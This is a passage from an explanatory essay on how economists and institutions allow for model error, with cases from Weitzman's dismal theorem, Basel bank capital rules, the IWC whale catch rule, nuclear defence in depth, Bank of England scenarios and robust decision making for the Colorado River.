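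An economist can avoid the infinity by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, as Weitzman himself did. But the answer then depends on that level. He based it on a number, λ (lambda), for how much consumption people would give up to make a catastrophe less likely. His equations imply that society would pay this share of its consumption to remove a probability q of the end of civilisation:

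share = λq ÷ (1 + λq)

Studies of the risk of a single person's death imply that λ is roughly 100. With that value and a q of 0.5%, society should pay 33% of its consumption. It should pay 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Nobody knows which value of λ is right for a whole civilisation.

Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying case. He estimated a chance of about 5% that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He called his figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". But he argued that setting a small, imprecise probability to exactly zero was no better, and that economists who leave out such extreme outcomes should have to explain why they don't matter.

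William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, replied in several papers, including *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected that the assumption about the value of money has absurd results. For example, the world would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. He also showed that the sum is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He measured the tail using economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that risk aversion would need to be about twice what Weitzman had assumed.

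That evidence is weaker than it looks, because even the worst collapses in Nordhaus's data, such as Liberia's, happened in countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. We can learn little from them about a disaster that strikes every country at once. Nordhaus's better argument is that the theorem doesn't include policy. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they might make the expected loss infinite without affecting what anyone should do. Decisions should depend on how much each option changes the tail.

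Nordhaus suggested a practical test, which he illustrated with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might first allow for earthquakes that come once a century and find that houses should be at least 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, they can use it. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the tail of rare earthquakes dominates the decision and no best distance exists. He concluded that nobody had yet shown that the tail dominates decisions about climate change in this way.

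In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of these criticisms, Weitzman said his main ideas didn't depend on the exact mathematics. He also argued that Nordhaus's own models value money in the way Nordhaus was now calling unrealistic. If so, the models' results depend on an assumption that Nordhaus doesn't believe at the extremes.

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested whether estimates of the social cost of carbon have an infinite average. They ran the models DICE, PAGE and FUND 100,000 times each with different inputs. DICE and PAGE showed no sign of an infinite average, but FUND did when the discount rate was low. They also could not rule out an infinite average for 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. These tests can detect a fat tail in a model, but not in the world. PAGE, for instance, puts upper and lower limits on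 its uncertain inputs, which makes its tail thinner.

Weitzman's temperatures now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, although that range leaves out some of the slow releases of gas that worried him. His argument about modelling doesn't depend on those temperatures. If a model's answer changes with where the analyst stops counting extreme losses, she should say so and not present the answer as an ordinary estimate.

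The argument is much less helpful for deciding what to do, because the remedies can have fat tails too. If acting and not acting both have an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't rank them. Weitzman asked how to compare the tail of climate change with those of nuclear power or geoengineering, and said he did not know. He and Nordhaus both mention dangers from computers in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes that might each need this kind of analysis, but on intuition he considered them less critical than climate change.

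### Keeping options open

The rules so far treat the decision as final, but governments can often act a little, learn more and then change course. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the value of being able to change course. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a company can flood a valley for a dam worth 100. The wild valley is equally likely to prove worth 0 or 180 to later generations, which is 90 on average, so building the dam looks slightly better. But suppose a year's delay would cost 15 and reveal the valley's worth. The company could then build if the valley is worth 0 and leave it alone if it is worth 180. That is worth 140 on average, or 125 after subtracting the cost of the delay. Waiting is better than building now because the company can use the new information, which it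 could not do if it had already flooded the valley.

Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is something to learn. If the year's delay would reveal nothing about the valley, the company would just lose 15 by waiting.

This argument can equally be a reason to act early, though people often cite it as a reason to wait. Suppose the government in the table will know in a year whether the harm is real. If it starts with moderate regulation and the harm is not real, it can then repeal the regulation and lose only 1 in total. If the harm is real, it will switch to strict regulation and lose 25 in total.

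- If the harm can still be stopped next year, the government should wait. It will lose 25 if the harm is real and nothing otherwise, which is 2.5 on average. Regulating now would lose 3.4 on average.
- If the harm can't be stopped once a year has passed, waiting has an expected loss of 10, and temporary regulation has one of only 3.4. The government should regulate now.
- If the government can't repeal or change the regulation either, the original table applies, and doing nothing is best again at 10.

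The chance of harm is 10% in every case, and the best choice depends on which mistake the government can undo. Often it can't fully undo either one. Weitzman noted that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but that money spent on clean technology can't be recovered either if the technology turns out to be unnecessary. The OECD similarly warns that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, since equipment built for one purpose may have no other use.

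Flexibility is also worth only so much to a government. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that in a choice between full development and none, the option value can't exceed the value of the information. In the table, perfect information would reduce the expected loss from 10 to 2.5, so it is worth at most 7.5. If keeping the choice open would add more than 7.5 to the expected loss, the government would do better to decide now. Hanemann added that some of his conclusions change when partial development is possible, as it is in many real decisions.

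The argument assumes that information arrives while the government waits, but some information arrives only if somebody acts. A central bank learns how strongly the economy responds to interest rates by changing them, and a regulator may not discover what a safety rule costs until some firms have to follow it. In such cases, policymakers can learn more from a small, reversible step than from another year of study.

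## How do institutions allow for model error?

Most institutions allow for model error in simpler ways than choosing a value of θ or drawing up a table of regrets. Bank supervisors add a margin to an estimate, whale scientists looked for a catch rule that works under many models, nuclear regulators require protection that doesn't depend on the calculated risk, and the Bank of England publishes scenarios as well as a forecast.

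### The multiplier on banks' estimates

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies can lose money quickly, so supervisors make them hold capital, owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main financial centres, let banks calculate the amount with their own models. A bank estimated its value at risk, the ten-day loss it should exceed only 1% of the time, and had to hold at least three times that much.

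If a bank's gains and losses follow a bell curve, the loss it exceeds 1% of the time is 2.33 standard deviations from the average. For any symmetrical curve, Chebyshev's inequality limits that loss to 7.07 standard deviations, about three times as far. Tripling the bank's estimate therefore covers almost any mistake about the curve's shape, provided that the bank has measured the standard deviation correctly.

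The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (1996) also wanted to check the models against results. In *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, it told banks to count their exceptions every quarter over the previous 250 or so trading days. An exception is a day on which a bank lost more than the model's one-day limit. An accurate model should produce two or three over that period.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the model is accurate | The same chance if its limit covers only 97% of days |
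|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and pass 13% of those that cover only 97% of days. For five to nine exceptions, the Committee therefore expected supervisors to normally raise a bank's multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was sound. For ten or more, the increase was almost automatic.

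The margin proved far too small in the financial crisis of 2007–08, when many large banks lost much more on trading than the capital they held against it. At UBS, for example, losses exceeded the model's limit on dozens of days. Like the formula behind the ratings of mortgage securities, the banks' models relied on data from calm years, so their risk estimates were so low that multiplying them by three or four still produced too little capital. The count of exceptions gave little warning because the models had passed in the calm years, and by the time they failed, the banks had already lost the money. The multiplier also depended on the number of exceptions, not their size, although the Committee had told supervisors to worry more about large ones.

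In 2009 the Committee made banks add a second estimate based on a period of severe market stress. It published a fuller replacement in January 2016, which Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) summarises. Under the new standard, banks estimate the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, using data from a stressed period, and multiply it by 1.5 to 2. The Committee halved the multiplier but tried to improve the underlying estimate. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that individual trading desks now face backtests too, and that a desk that fails must use a standard formula instead of its own model. The EU and Britain have both postponed these rules more than once.

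US supervisors also issued guidance on all the other models that banks use, in a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The central idea is "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by people who understand it, are independent enough to be objective about it, and have enough standing to get it changed. The agencies also advise banks to look for assumptions that several models share, since one mistake could then make all of those models wrong.

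But the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring this advice. They will step in only if it manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out AI systems that generate content or act on their own, because these are new and changing fast, but they plan to ask for information about them, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*. A bank that would rather not hear criticism of its models has less reason to follow this guidance than it had to follow the 1996 rules, which raised its capital requirement if its model had too many exceptions.

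### A catch limit tested on imaginary whales

In the early 1980s the International Whaling Commission (IWC) paused commercial whaling. According to Hammond and Donovan, one reason was that scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to calculate safe catches with existing methods. Whales are hard to count, and nobody knew exactly how many there had been before whaling began. Catch records were also unreliable. It later emerged that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 more whales than they reported.

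More research would not have removed these doubts quickly, so the IWC's scientists looked for a rule that would set tolerable catches even if their assumptions about the whales were wrong. They simulated whale populations and used each candidate rule to set catches over 100 simulated years. The computer tracked the true number of whales, but the rule used only the kind of faulty counts and catch records that a real manager would have. In some trials the true past catches were twice the recorded ones. In others, surveys regularly counted too many whales, or a disaster killed half the population.

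The scientists tried several rules this way and in 1991 chose one by Justin Cooke, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*. It uses a very simple population model that ignores the whales' ages and sexes. Let P be the number of whales now, D that number as a share of the population before whaling, and μ (mu) a measure of how fast the population can grow. Then

catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

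and the limit is zero if D is 0.54 or less. With 10,000 whales, a μ of 0.02 and a D of 0.80, whalers could take 156 a year. If the same 10,000 whales were only 60% of the original population, they could take 36.

Nobody knows μ or D, so the rule calculates a limit for every plausible combination and weights each by how well it fits the data. It then picks a limit slightly below the middle of the resulting range. The rule also gives new surveys much less weight than ordinary statistics would, so one odd survey can't change the limit much. If eight years pass without a survey, the limit starts to fall by 20% a year. Whalers therefore usually get a lower limit when the data are poor or out of date, much as banks in the yellow zone had to hold more capital when their models were in doubt.

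Testing doesn't settle how many whales there should be. Cooke, in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*, explains that managers can tune a catch rule to get the balance they prefer between competing goals. The IWC tuned its rule so that, in a standard trial, the population would be at 72% of its original size after a century. Japan, which left the IWC in 2019, uses the same rule but tunes it to 60%, which allows larger catches and makes its disagreement with the IWC about the target explicit.

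The Scientific Committee recommended the rule unanimously in 1993, and the US National Marine Fisheries Service conducted its own review that October. The IWC adopted the rule in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial catches, because its members disagree about whether anyone should hunt whales at all. Norway uses it for minke whales (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006, *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*), but Norwegian whalers usually catch fewer whales than the limit allows, so their experience is not a severe test of the rule.

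Most of the evidence for the rule therefore comes from simulations, and those had gaps. Martien, Gregovich and Punt, in *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure*, point out that most of the original trials assumed either one population or two that never mixed. No trial compared different rates of movement between groups. These rates matter because whalers could wipe out one local group while the total still looked healthy, and whether other whales would replace it depends on how much they move.

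Trials of a hundred years may also be too short. *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2008) recommends trials of 300 years because the simulated populations settle down so slowly. McHugh (2011) found that the rule worked well on a simulated long-lived fish, but only after she changed its benchmark for an unfished population. The rule does tolerate error, but only errors like those in the trials.

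### Barriers that work when the calculation is wrong

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a nuclear regulator to measure the risk by counting them. In the early 1970s the US government asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to calculate it. His team traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. For instance, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pump then fails one time in 100, that chain leads to disaster once in 100,000 years.

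Stephen Hanauer, a government safety adviser, was uneasy about undertaking the Reactor Safety Study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study, published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked its data, calculations and comparisons with other risks.

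The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they thought its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated", according to the NRC's summary of their report. They still admired the method. Lewis agreed in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

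The best estimate in an industry reanalysis, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, was that the study's average risk was 12 times too high, but its error range was 13 times too narrow. Other industry analysts accepted only that the bounds were "perhaps understated", according to *WASH-1400* (1981). So the people most inclined to defend reactors disputed how much the study had understated its uncertainty more than whether it had done so.

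The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC also said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. When the NRC produced an updated study in 1989, it sent the draft out for peer review.

The NRC could withdraw its support for the number without closing any reactors because it had not based their licences on it. It relied mainly on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, each meant to work if the others fail. Metal tubes seal in the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the core, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Operators also need back-up pumps and power supplies, and local authorities need evacuation plans. A plant must have a containment building even if its owner calculates that the core will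 never melt.

In March 1979, soon after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped. The Rasmussen study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers while regulators were concentrating on the sudden rupture of large pipes. Its model was good for identifying likely sources of trouble, though inadequate for estimating the total risk.

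Layers of defence protect much less if one event can break several of them. Three independent layers that each fail one time in 100 would all fail together only one time in a million, as with the three arguments for the collider's safety. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that disables all three raises the total to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the back-up generators and electrical equipment that several layers needed. The owner had planned for a wave of less than 6 metres. Three reactors melted down. Engineers can use defence in depth without calculating the total risk, but they still need a model to decide how strong each layer should be.

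### Scenarios at the Bank of England

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation near 2%. A change in rates takes a year or more to have its full effect, so the Bank has to act on what it expects to happen. For years it built its public explanations around one central forecast, with a "fan chart" of widening bands showing the probability of other results. Then, like other central banks, it failed to foresee the surge in inflation that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

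In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of six other central banks and of other British forecasters. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. Given both findings, a better forecaster might not have been much more accurate.

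Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank built and used its forecasts. Some of its software was out of date, and staff had patched its main economic model so often that they struggled to test other assumptions. They usually started from the previous forecast and changed it slightly, using their judgement to cover up the model's faults. This could make them slow to notice that the economy had changed. The central forecast also assumed that interest rates would follow the path that financial markets expected, even when the committee setting the rates expected something else.

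Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England play down its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios, including some showing what its policy would do if a key assumption about the economy were wrong. He also wanted to drop the fan charts, which he said had "weak conceptual foundations", according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations. In a Bank of England speech, deputy governor Clare Lombardelli called the move away from a central forecast "quite a philosophical change".

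In practice the Bank has changed less than that suggests. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) said that the Bank would keep a central projection that most of the committee considers a reasonable baseline, and would keep the fan charts for now, basing them on past forecast errors. There is some evidence for keeping the charts, since *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds in those for inflation had been fairly accurate, though the odds for economic growth were less so.

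Other changes are more substantial. At the launch of a new report format in November 2025, the Bank's governor presented detailed scenarios with examples of how interest rates might respond to each (Bailey, 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). In January 2026 the Bank published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) on its past errors.

A war in the Middle East soon tested the new approach. In February 2026 the Bank of England's central projection had inflation falling to 2.0% by the third quarter, and the scenarios in that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) dealt mainly with persistent inflation and weak demand. The war then pushed up energy prices, and in April the Bank dropped the central forecast and published three scenarios instead (Reuters, 2026). According to the April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation would peak a little above 3.5% in two of them and above 6% in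 the third.

In *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026), Michael Brown, an analyst at a trading firm, complained that the Bank of England's three scenarios were "too disparate to provide any signal at all". Former members of the Bank's rate-setting committee told Central Banking that the approach still suited such uncertain times (*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*). Both have a point. The Bank calculated what simple rules for interest rates would recommend in each scenario, but it admitted that those rules assume everyone knows which scenario will happen. The committee could have compared each interest rate's regret (how much worse it would do than the best rate for a given scenario) across the three, but it relied on judgement and left the rate at 3.75%.

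Herrera (2026), in *BoE Holds, Shows Limited Inflation Worries*, reports that by July the Bank had returned to a central projection but warned that inflation was more likely to exceed it than fall below it. In September inflation was 3.5%, 0.4 percentage points above the July projection. The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projects that inflation will reach about 5% in mid-2027, and the committee raised the interest rate to 4%.

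That new path lies between the milder April scenarios and the severe one, so the April range has held up better than February's central projection. But the scenarios had an advantage, because the Bank wrote them after the war had begun. Nobody can say yet whether they led to better decisions on interest rates.

### What each device needs

| Device | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
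| Margin on an estimate | Frequent results to compare with the estimate, and a supervisor who can raise the margin | The estimate is wrong by more than the margin |
| Rule tested on many models | A long list of possible errors, new data every few years, and an agreed goal | The real error is not on the list |
| Layers of protection | Knowledge of what must not happen, and layers that don't fail together | One event breaks several layers |
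| Published scenarios | Decision-makers who can change course often | Nobody knows how much weight to give each scenario |

Fast feedback matters most for margins. A bank gets about 250 results a year and can still miss a danger that appears once in a generation. Some AI rules include a margin for something that has never happened, which is a guess about how wrong another guess might be. The Bank of England sees a new inflation figure every month and can soon reverse a change in interest rates, so it can use scenarios without giving them probabilities. A mistake in managing whales may take decades to show up in the population, so managers had to do most of their testing on a computer beforehand. Layers need the least feedback, since a containment building works whether or not anyone has estimated the risk correctly. But layers can be very expensive, and engineers can build them only if they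 know what the layers have to contain.

Banks and whalers gain when the estimated danger is low, so someone independent has to check their figures or set the rule in advance. Nuclear plant owners pay for safety layers they hope never to use, so they need an inspector too. The Bank of England has less to gain from a wrong forecast, but it can still be slow to admit one, and an outsider had to point out how outdated its software had become.

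An institution can also combine ways of allowing for model error. Since the financial crisis, the Basel Committee has required banks to hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposures, however low their models estimate the risk to be. This minimum would still work if every estimate of value at risk were wrong. But it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan of the same size, so a bank close to the minimum has a reason to prefer the loan.

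## How can one plan without trusting a forecast?

The whale scientists tested their catch rules on many simulated populations because they knew too little about the real ones. Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, extends this idea to public policy. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

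RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and the British fleet needed about two months to get there. Sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to use that time to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. RDM's answer is that analysts may be able to use a model to find out which futures would ruin a plan, even if they can't use it to predict the future.

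### Testing a plan until it fails

Analysts using robust decision making (RDM) start with the plans and look for what would make each one fail, instead of following the usual approach of agreeing on a forecast and then finding the plan that suits it best. RAND used this five-step method in an early study of whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, or both.

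1. The people involved list their goals, options and uncertainties, and the models that connect them. The RAND team compared a tax, subsidies, both together, and doing nothing, and measured world economic output and emissions. In its model, firms chose between energy technologies and learned from each other's experience. Thirty of the model's inputs were uncertain.
2. Analysts run every option through many combinations of the uncertain inputs. The team kept only combinations that reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, and chose 1,611 that differed from each other as much as possible. All of them fitted the past, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.
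3. Analysts look for the conditions that separate an option's failures from its successes.
4. They revise the options to deal with those conditions, often by adding a measure that takes effect only if a warning sign appears, and then test them again.
5. They compare the options that remain and show what people would give up by choosing each one. In the RAND study, the tax and subsidies together had low regret in the widest range of futures, and also had the smallest maximum regret.

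The process doesn't have to end with one chosen option. If a group learns in the third step that every option fails in the same way, it can go back to the first step to look for new ones.

### Describing the failures

Suppose a city tests a water plan in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200 of them. The mayor can't do much with a list of 200 failures, but she can use a short description of what they have in common. Analysts often find such a description with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

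PRIM starts with an imaginary box that holds all 1,000 futures, of which 20% are failures. It tests cutting a thin slice, say 50 futures, off each side of the box. One slice holds the futures with the most rain, another those with the slowest growth in demand for water, and so on. Suppose the 50 wettest futures include no failures. Cutting them would leave 200 failures among 950 futures, or 21.1%. If the 50 futures with the slowest growth in demand include two failures, cutting those would leave 198 among 950, or 20.8%. PRIM cuts the wettest futures because that leaves a higher share of failures, then repeats the process. The slices are thin so that one poor cut doesn't remove many failures.

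After many cuts, the box might hold only futures in which rainfall is at least 15% below average and demand grows by more than 1% a year. Suppose the box holds 180 futures and the plan fails in 150 of them. Then 83% of the futures in the box are failures, and the box contains 75% of all the failures. More cuts would raise the first figure but lower the second. Extra conditions might describe the failures more accurately, but the mayor would find them harder to follow, so the analyst has to compromise.

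The city now only needs to judge whether a future inside the box is likely enough to justify a more cautious plan. Suppose the plan costs 10 in ordinary futures and 110 in those inside the box, while the more cautious plan costs 15 and 60. The cautious plan is cheaper on average if the chance of a future inside the box is above about 9%, another break-even probability. Experts who can't agree whether that chance is 15% or 40% can still agree on the cautious plan.

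### Deciding in advance when to change course

The revised plan is often an adaptive plan, which states in advance what people will monitor and which findings will lead them to change it. One method for designing such plans is adaptive pathways, which the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013.

Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop working. A sea wall might work until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. Forecasts disagree about when that will happen, but the wall's limit is the same under all of them. Planners then map which measures can follow which, because some early choices rule out later ones. If a town lets developers build right behind its wall, for example, it may have no room for a wider one.

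Finally, they choose the signs to watch and the readings that will trigger the next measure. The trigger must come well before the limit, since building takes time. If a new wall takes 15 years to build and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, the town must start when the rise reaches 35 centimetres to finish by the limit of 50. At 2 centimetres a year, it must start at 20. So the town needs a reasonable forecast for the next 15 years, but not one for 2100.

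London's flood defences are an example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city since the early 1980s. In 2012 the Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which assumed about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but included larger measures in case the rise reached 2.7 metres. The agency would maintain the existing defences, then raise the river walls, and later either improve the Barrier or build a new one. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow and the condition of the walls. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and said the government must decide on the Barrier's future by 2040 so that an improved or new one can be working by 2070.

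A warning sign can be hard to interpret. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier winter, and then only a few times in each of the next several. A planner who treated that winter as the trigger would have acted much too early. Waiting for a long average guards against this mistake but delays action when the change is real.

### The Colorado River after 2026

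About 40 million people depend on the Colorado River, and the main rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, used RDM's tools to compare new rules. According to its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the agency began investing in better predictions of the river's flow in 2004 but made only limited progress. It also concluded that the probabilities in its earlier plans had not conveyed the real danger and contributed to too little protection against the drought that began in 2000.

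The Bureau of Reclamation tested each plan on 400 possible series of future flows, described in its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the January draft. Half came from flows recorded since 1988, climate models, and a statistical model in which the river keeps drying and its flow becomes more variable. To fill the gaps, an algorithm picked 200 more that were as different as possible from the first 200 and from each other. Fifty of these repeated a severe drought of the late sixteenth century.

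The Bureau of Reclamation combined each series with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which made 1,200 futures for each plan (*DMDU Overview and Approach*, 2026). It then worked with specialists to set goals for 17 subjects, such as electricity, fish and air quality. One of the most important goals was to keep the surface of Lake Powell at least 3,500 feet above sea level. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that engineers are reluctant to rely on for long.

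The table gives some of the results, with flows and cuts in millions of acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. The flow is what the river would carry if nobody upstream took water out.

| Plan | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet until 2039 | Futures in which Lake Mead stays above 975 feet until 2039 | Average flow over 2027–2036 at which Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet | Largest yearly cut to users |
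|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 19.6 or less | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 11.9 or less | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 69% or 81%, depending on how users share the cuts | 12.5 or less | 2.1 |
| Preferred | 58% | 72% | 10.1 or less | 3.6 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 9.3 or less | 3.0 |
| Maximum Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 8.1 or less | 4.0 |

The Colorado River averaged 12.1 million acre-feet a year from 2016 to 2025, so Lake Powell would probably fail under the Supply Driven plan even if the next decade were no drier than the last. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8. The Bureau's preferred plan would probably fail if the average fell to 10.1, about 15% below that record, and the Bureau called this "reasonably unlikely" in the next ten years. But it also estimated that 2017 to 2026 would set a new record low of about 11.5.

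The Bureau's reassurance is hard to reconcile with its other results. Lake Powell falls below 3,500 feet under the preferred plan in 42% of the futures, yet only about a tenth of the flow series in the January draft averaged less than 11 million acre-feet over the whole period to 2060. Many of the failures must therefore happen at flows well above 10.1 million acre-feet. The two results cover slightly different periods, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The Bureau also applied PRIM to one measure of flow at a time, to keep the results easy to read. An average doesn't capture the order of wet and dry years, and a few dry years at the start, while the reservoirs are already low, could cause a failure in an otherwise ordinary decade.

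The government adopted the preferred plan on 21 August 2026, after the seven states that share the river failed to agree in years of talks. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) sets broad limits for ten years, and the department expects to issue detailed rules within them every two years. The first rules cut the combined yearly supply of Arizona, California and Nevada by 1.25 million acre-feet, from 7.5 million. Arizona loses 27% of its share, Nevada 17% and California 10%, according to the National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*.

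The ten-year framework is only partly an adaptive plan. If forecasters expect Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet, the department must consult others about further action, but the framework doesn't set that action in advance. The two-year rules are more specific, but nobody knows yet what the rules for 2029 will require.

Nevada sued three days after the decision, arguing in part that the department had not properly assessed the harm from the cuts. Arizona asked to join the case in October, objecting that the four upstream states face no compulsory cuts. A water lawyer told KJZZ that the suit doesn't ask for an immediate pause, so the new rules will probably stay in force for some time (*Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada*, 2026). The federal government has since asked for more time to respond (ABC15, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's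 Colorado River lawsuit*).

### Hidden probabilities

Critics of RDM object that whoever chooses the futures is choosing probabilities without admitting it. A score like the preferred plan's 58% gives every future equal weight, so it depends on how many dry ones the analysts include. Suppose one plan succeeds in 90% of wet futures and 20% of dry ones, and another succeeds in 60% and 40%. The first plan scores higher if half the futures are dry (55% to 50%), but the second scores higher if four-fifths are dry (44% to 34%).

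The Bureau made such choices when it discarded 996 of the 5,600 series from one source because it found their high flows dubious, but did not filter very dry series in the same way. That may have been sensible, since the river has been drying for decades, but it was a judgement about what is likely. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) reports that the Bureau meant the set to identify dangerous conditions, not to predict the future. The Bureau says it uses the scores only to rank plans, but in the example above even the ranking depends on the mix.

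A stronger reply is that the conditions under which a plan fails depend much less on the mix of futures tested. If a plan always fails in a decade when the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet, adding more wet futures won't change that. But someone still has to judge how likely such a decade is, as the Bureau did when it called failure reasonably unlikely. With RDM, people can put off that judgment until they know which probability matters, and a rough estimate may then be enough.

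### The cost of robust plans

A plan that does tolerably well in every future may not be the best plan for any of them, and it can require large sacrifices in the futures that people consider most likely. The Maximum Flexibility plan protects Lake Powell in 94% of futures, but it can cut the water supplied to farms and cities by up to 4 million acre-feet a year. If the river recovers, some of those cuts will have been unnecessary.

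Defenders of RDM reply that analysts can show this tradeoff openly and let people decide how much protection they want. The preferred plan is one such compromise, with smaller average cuts than the most protective plans but lower scores for Lake Powell. Analysts can also measure regret, which counts excessive caution as a failure. These replies seem right, but they mean that calling a plan "robust" reflects someone's judgment about which losses count and how large a loss is acceptable. Different measures of robustness can also rank the same plans differently.

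An adaptive plan can lower the cost by postponing the most expensive measures, but it leaves other people less certain about how to plan. For example, cuts to Colorado River water could reach about 40% of the three downstream states' supply after 2028, and a farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard would want to know whether they will. Arizona wants the court to cancel the ten-year framework but keep the rules for 2027 and 2028 because they are more predictable, according to KSUT's *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit* (2026).

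### Futures that nobody included

Running a model 1,200 times doesn't help if the real danger is missing from every run, as it would have been for the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb.

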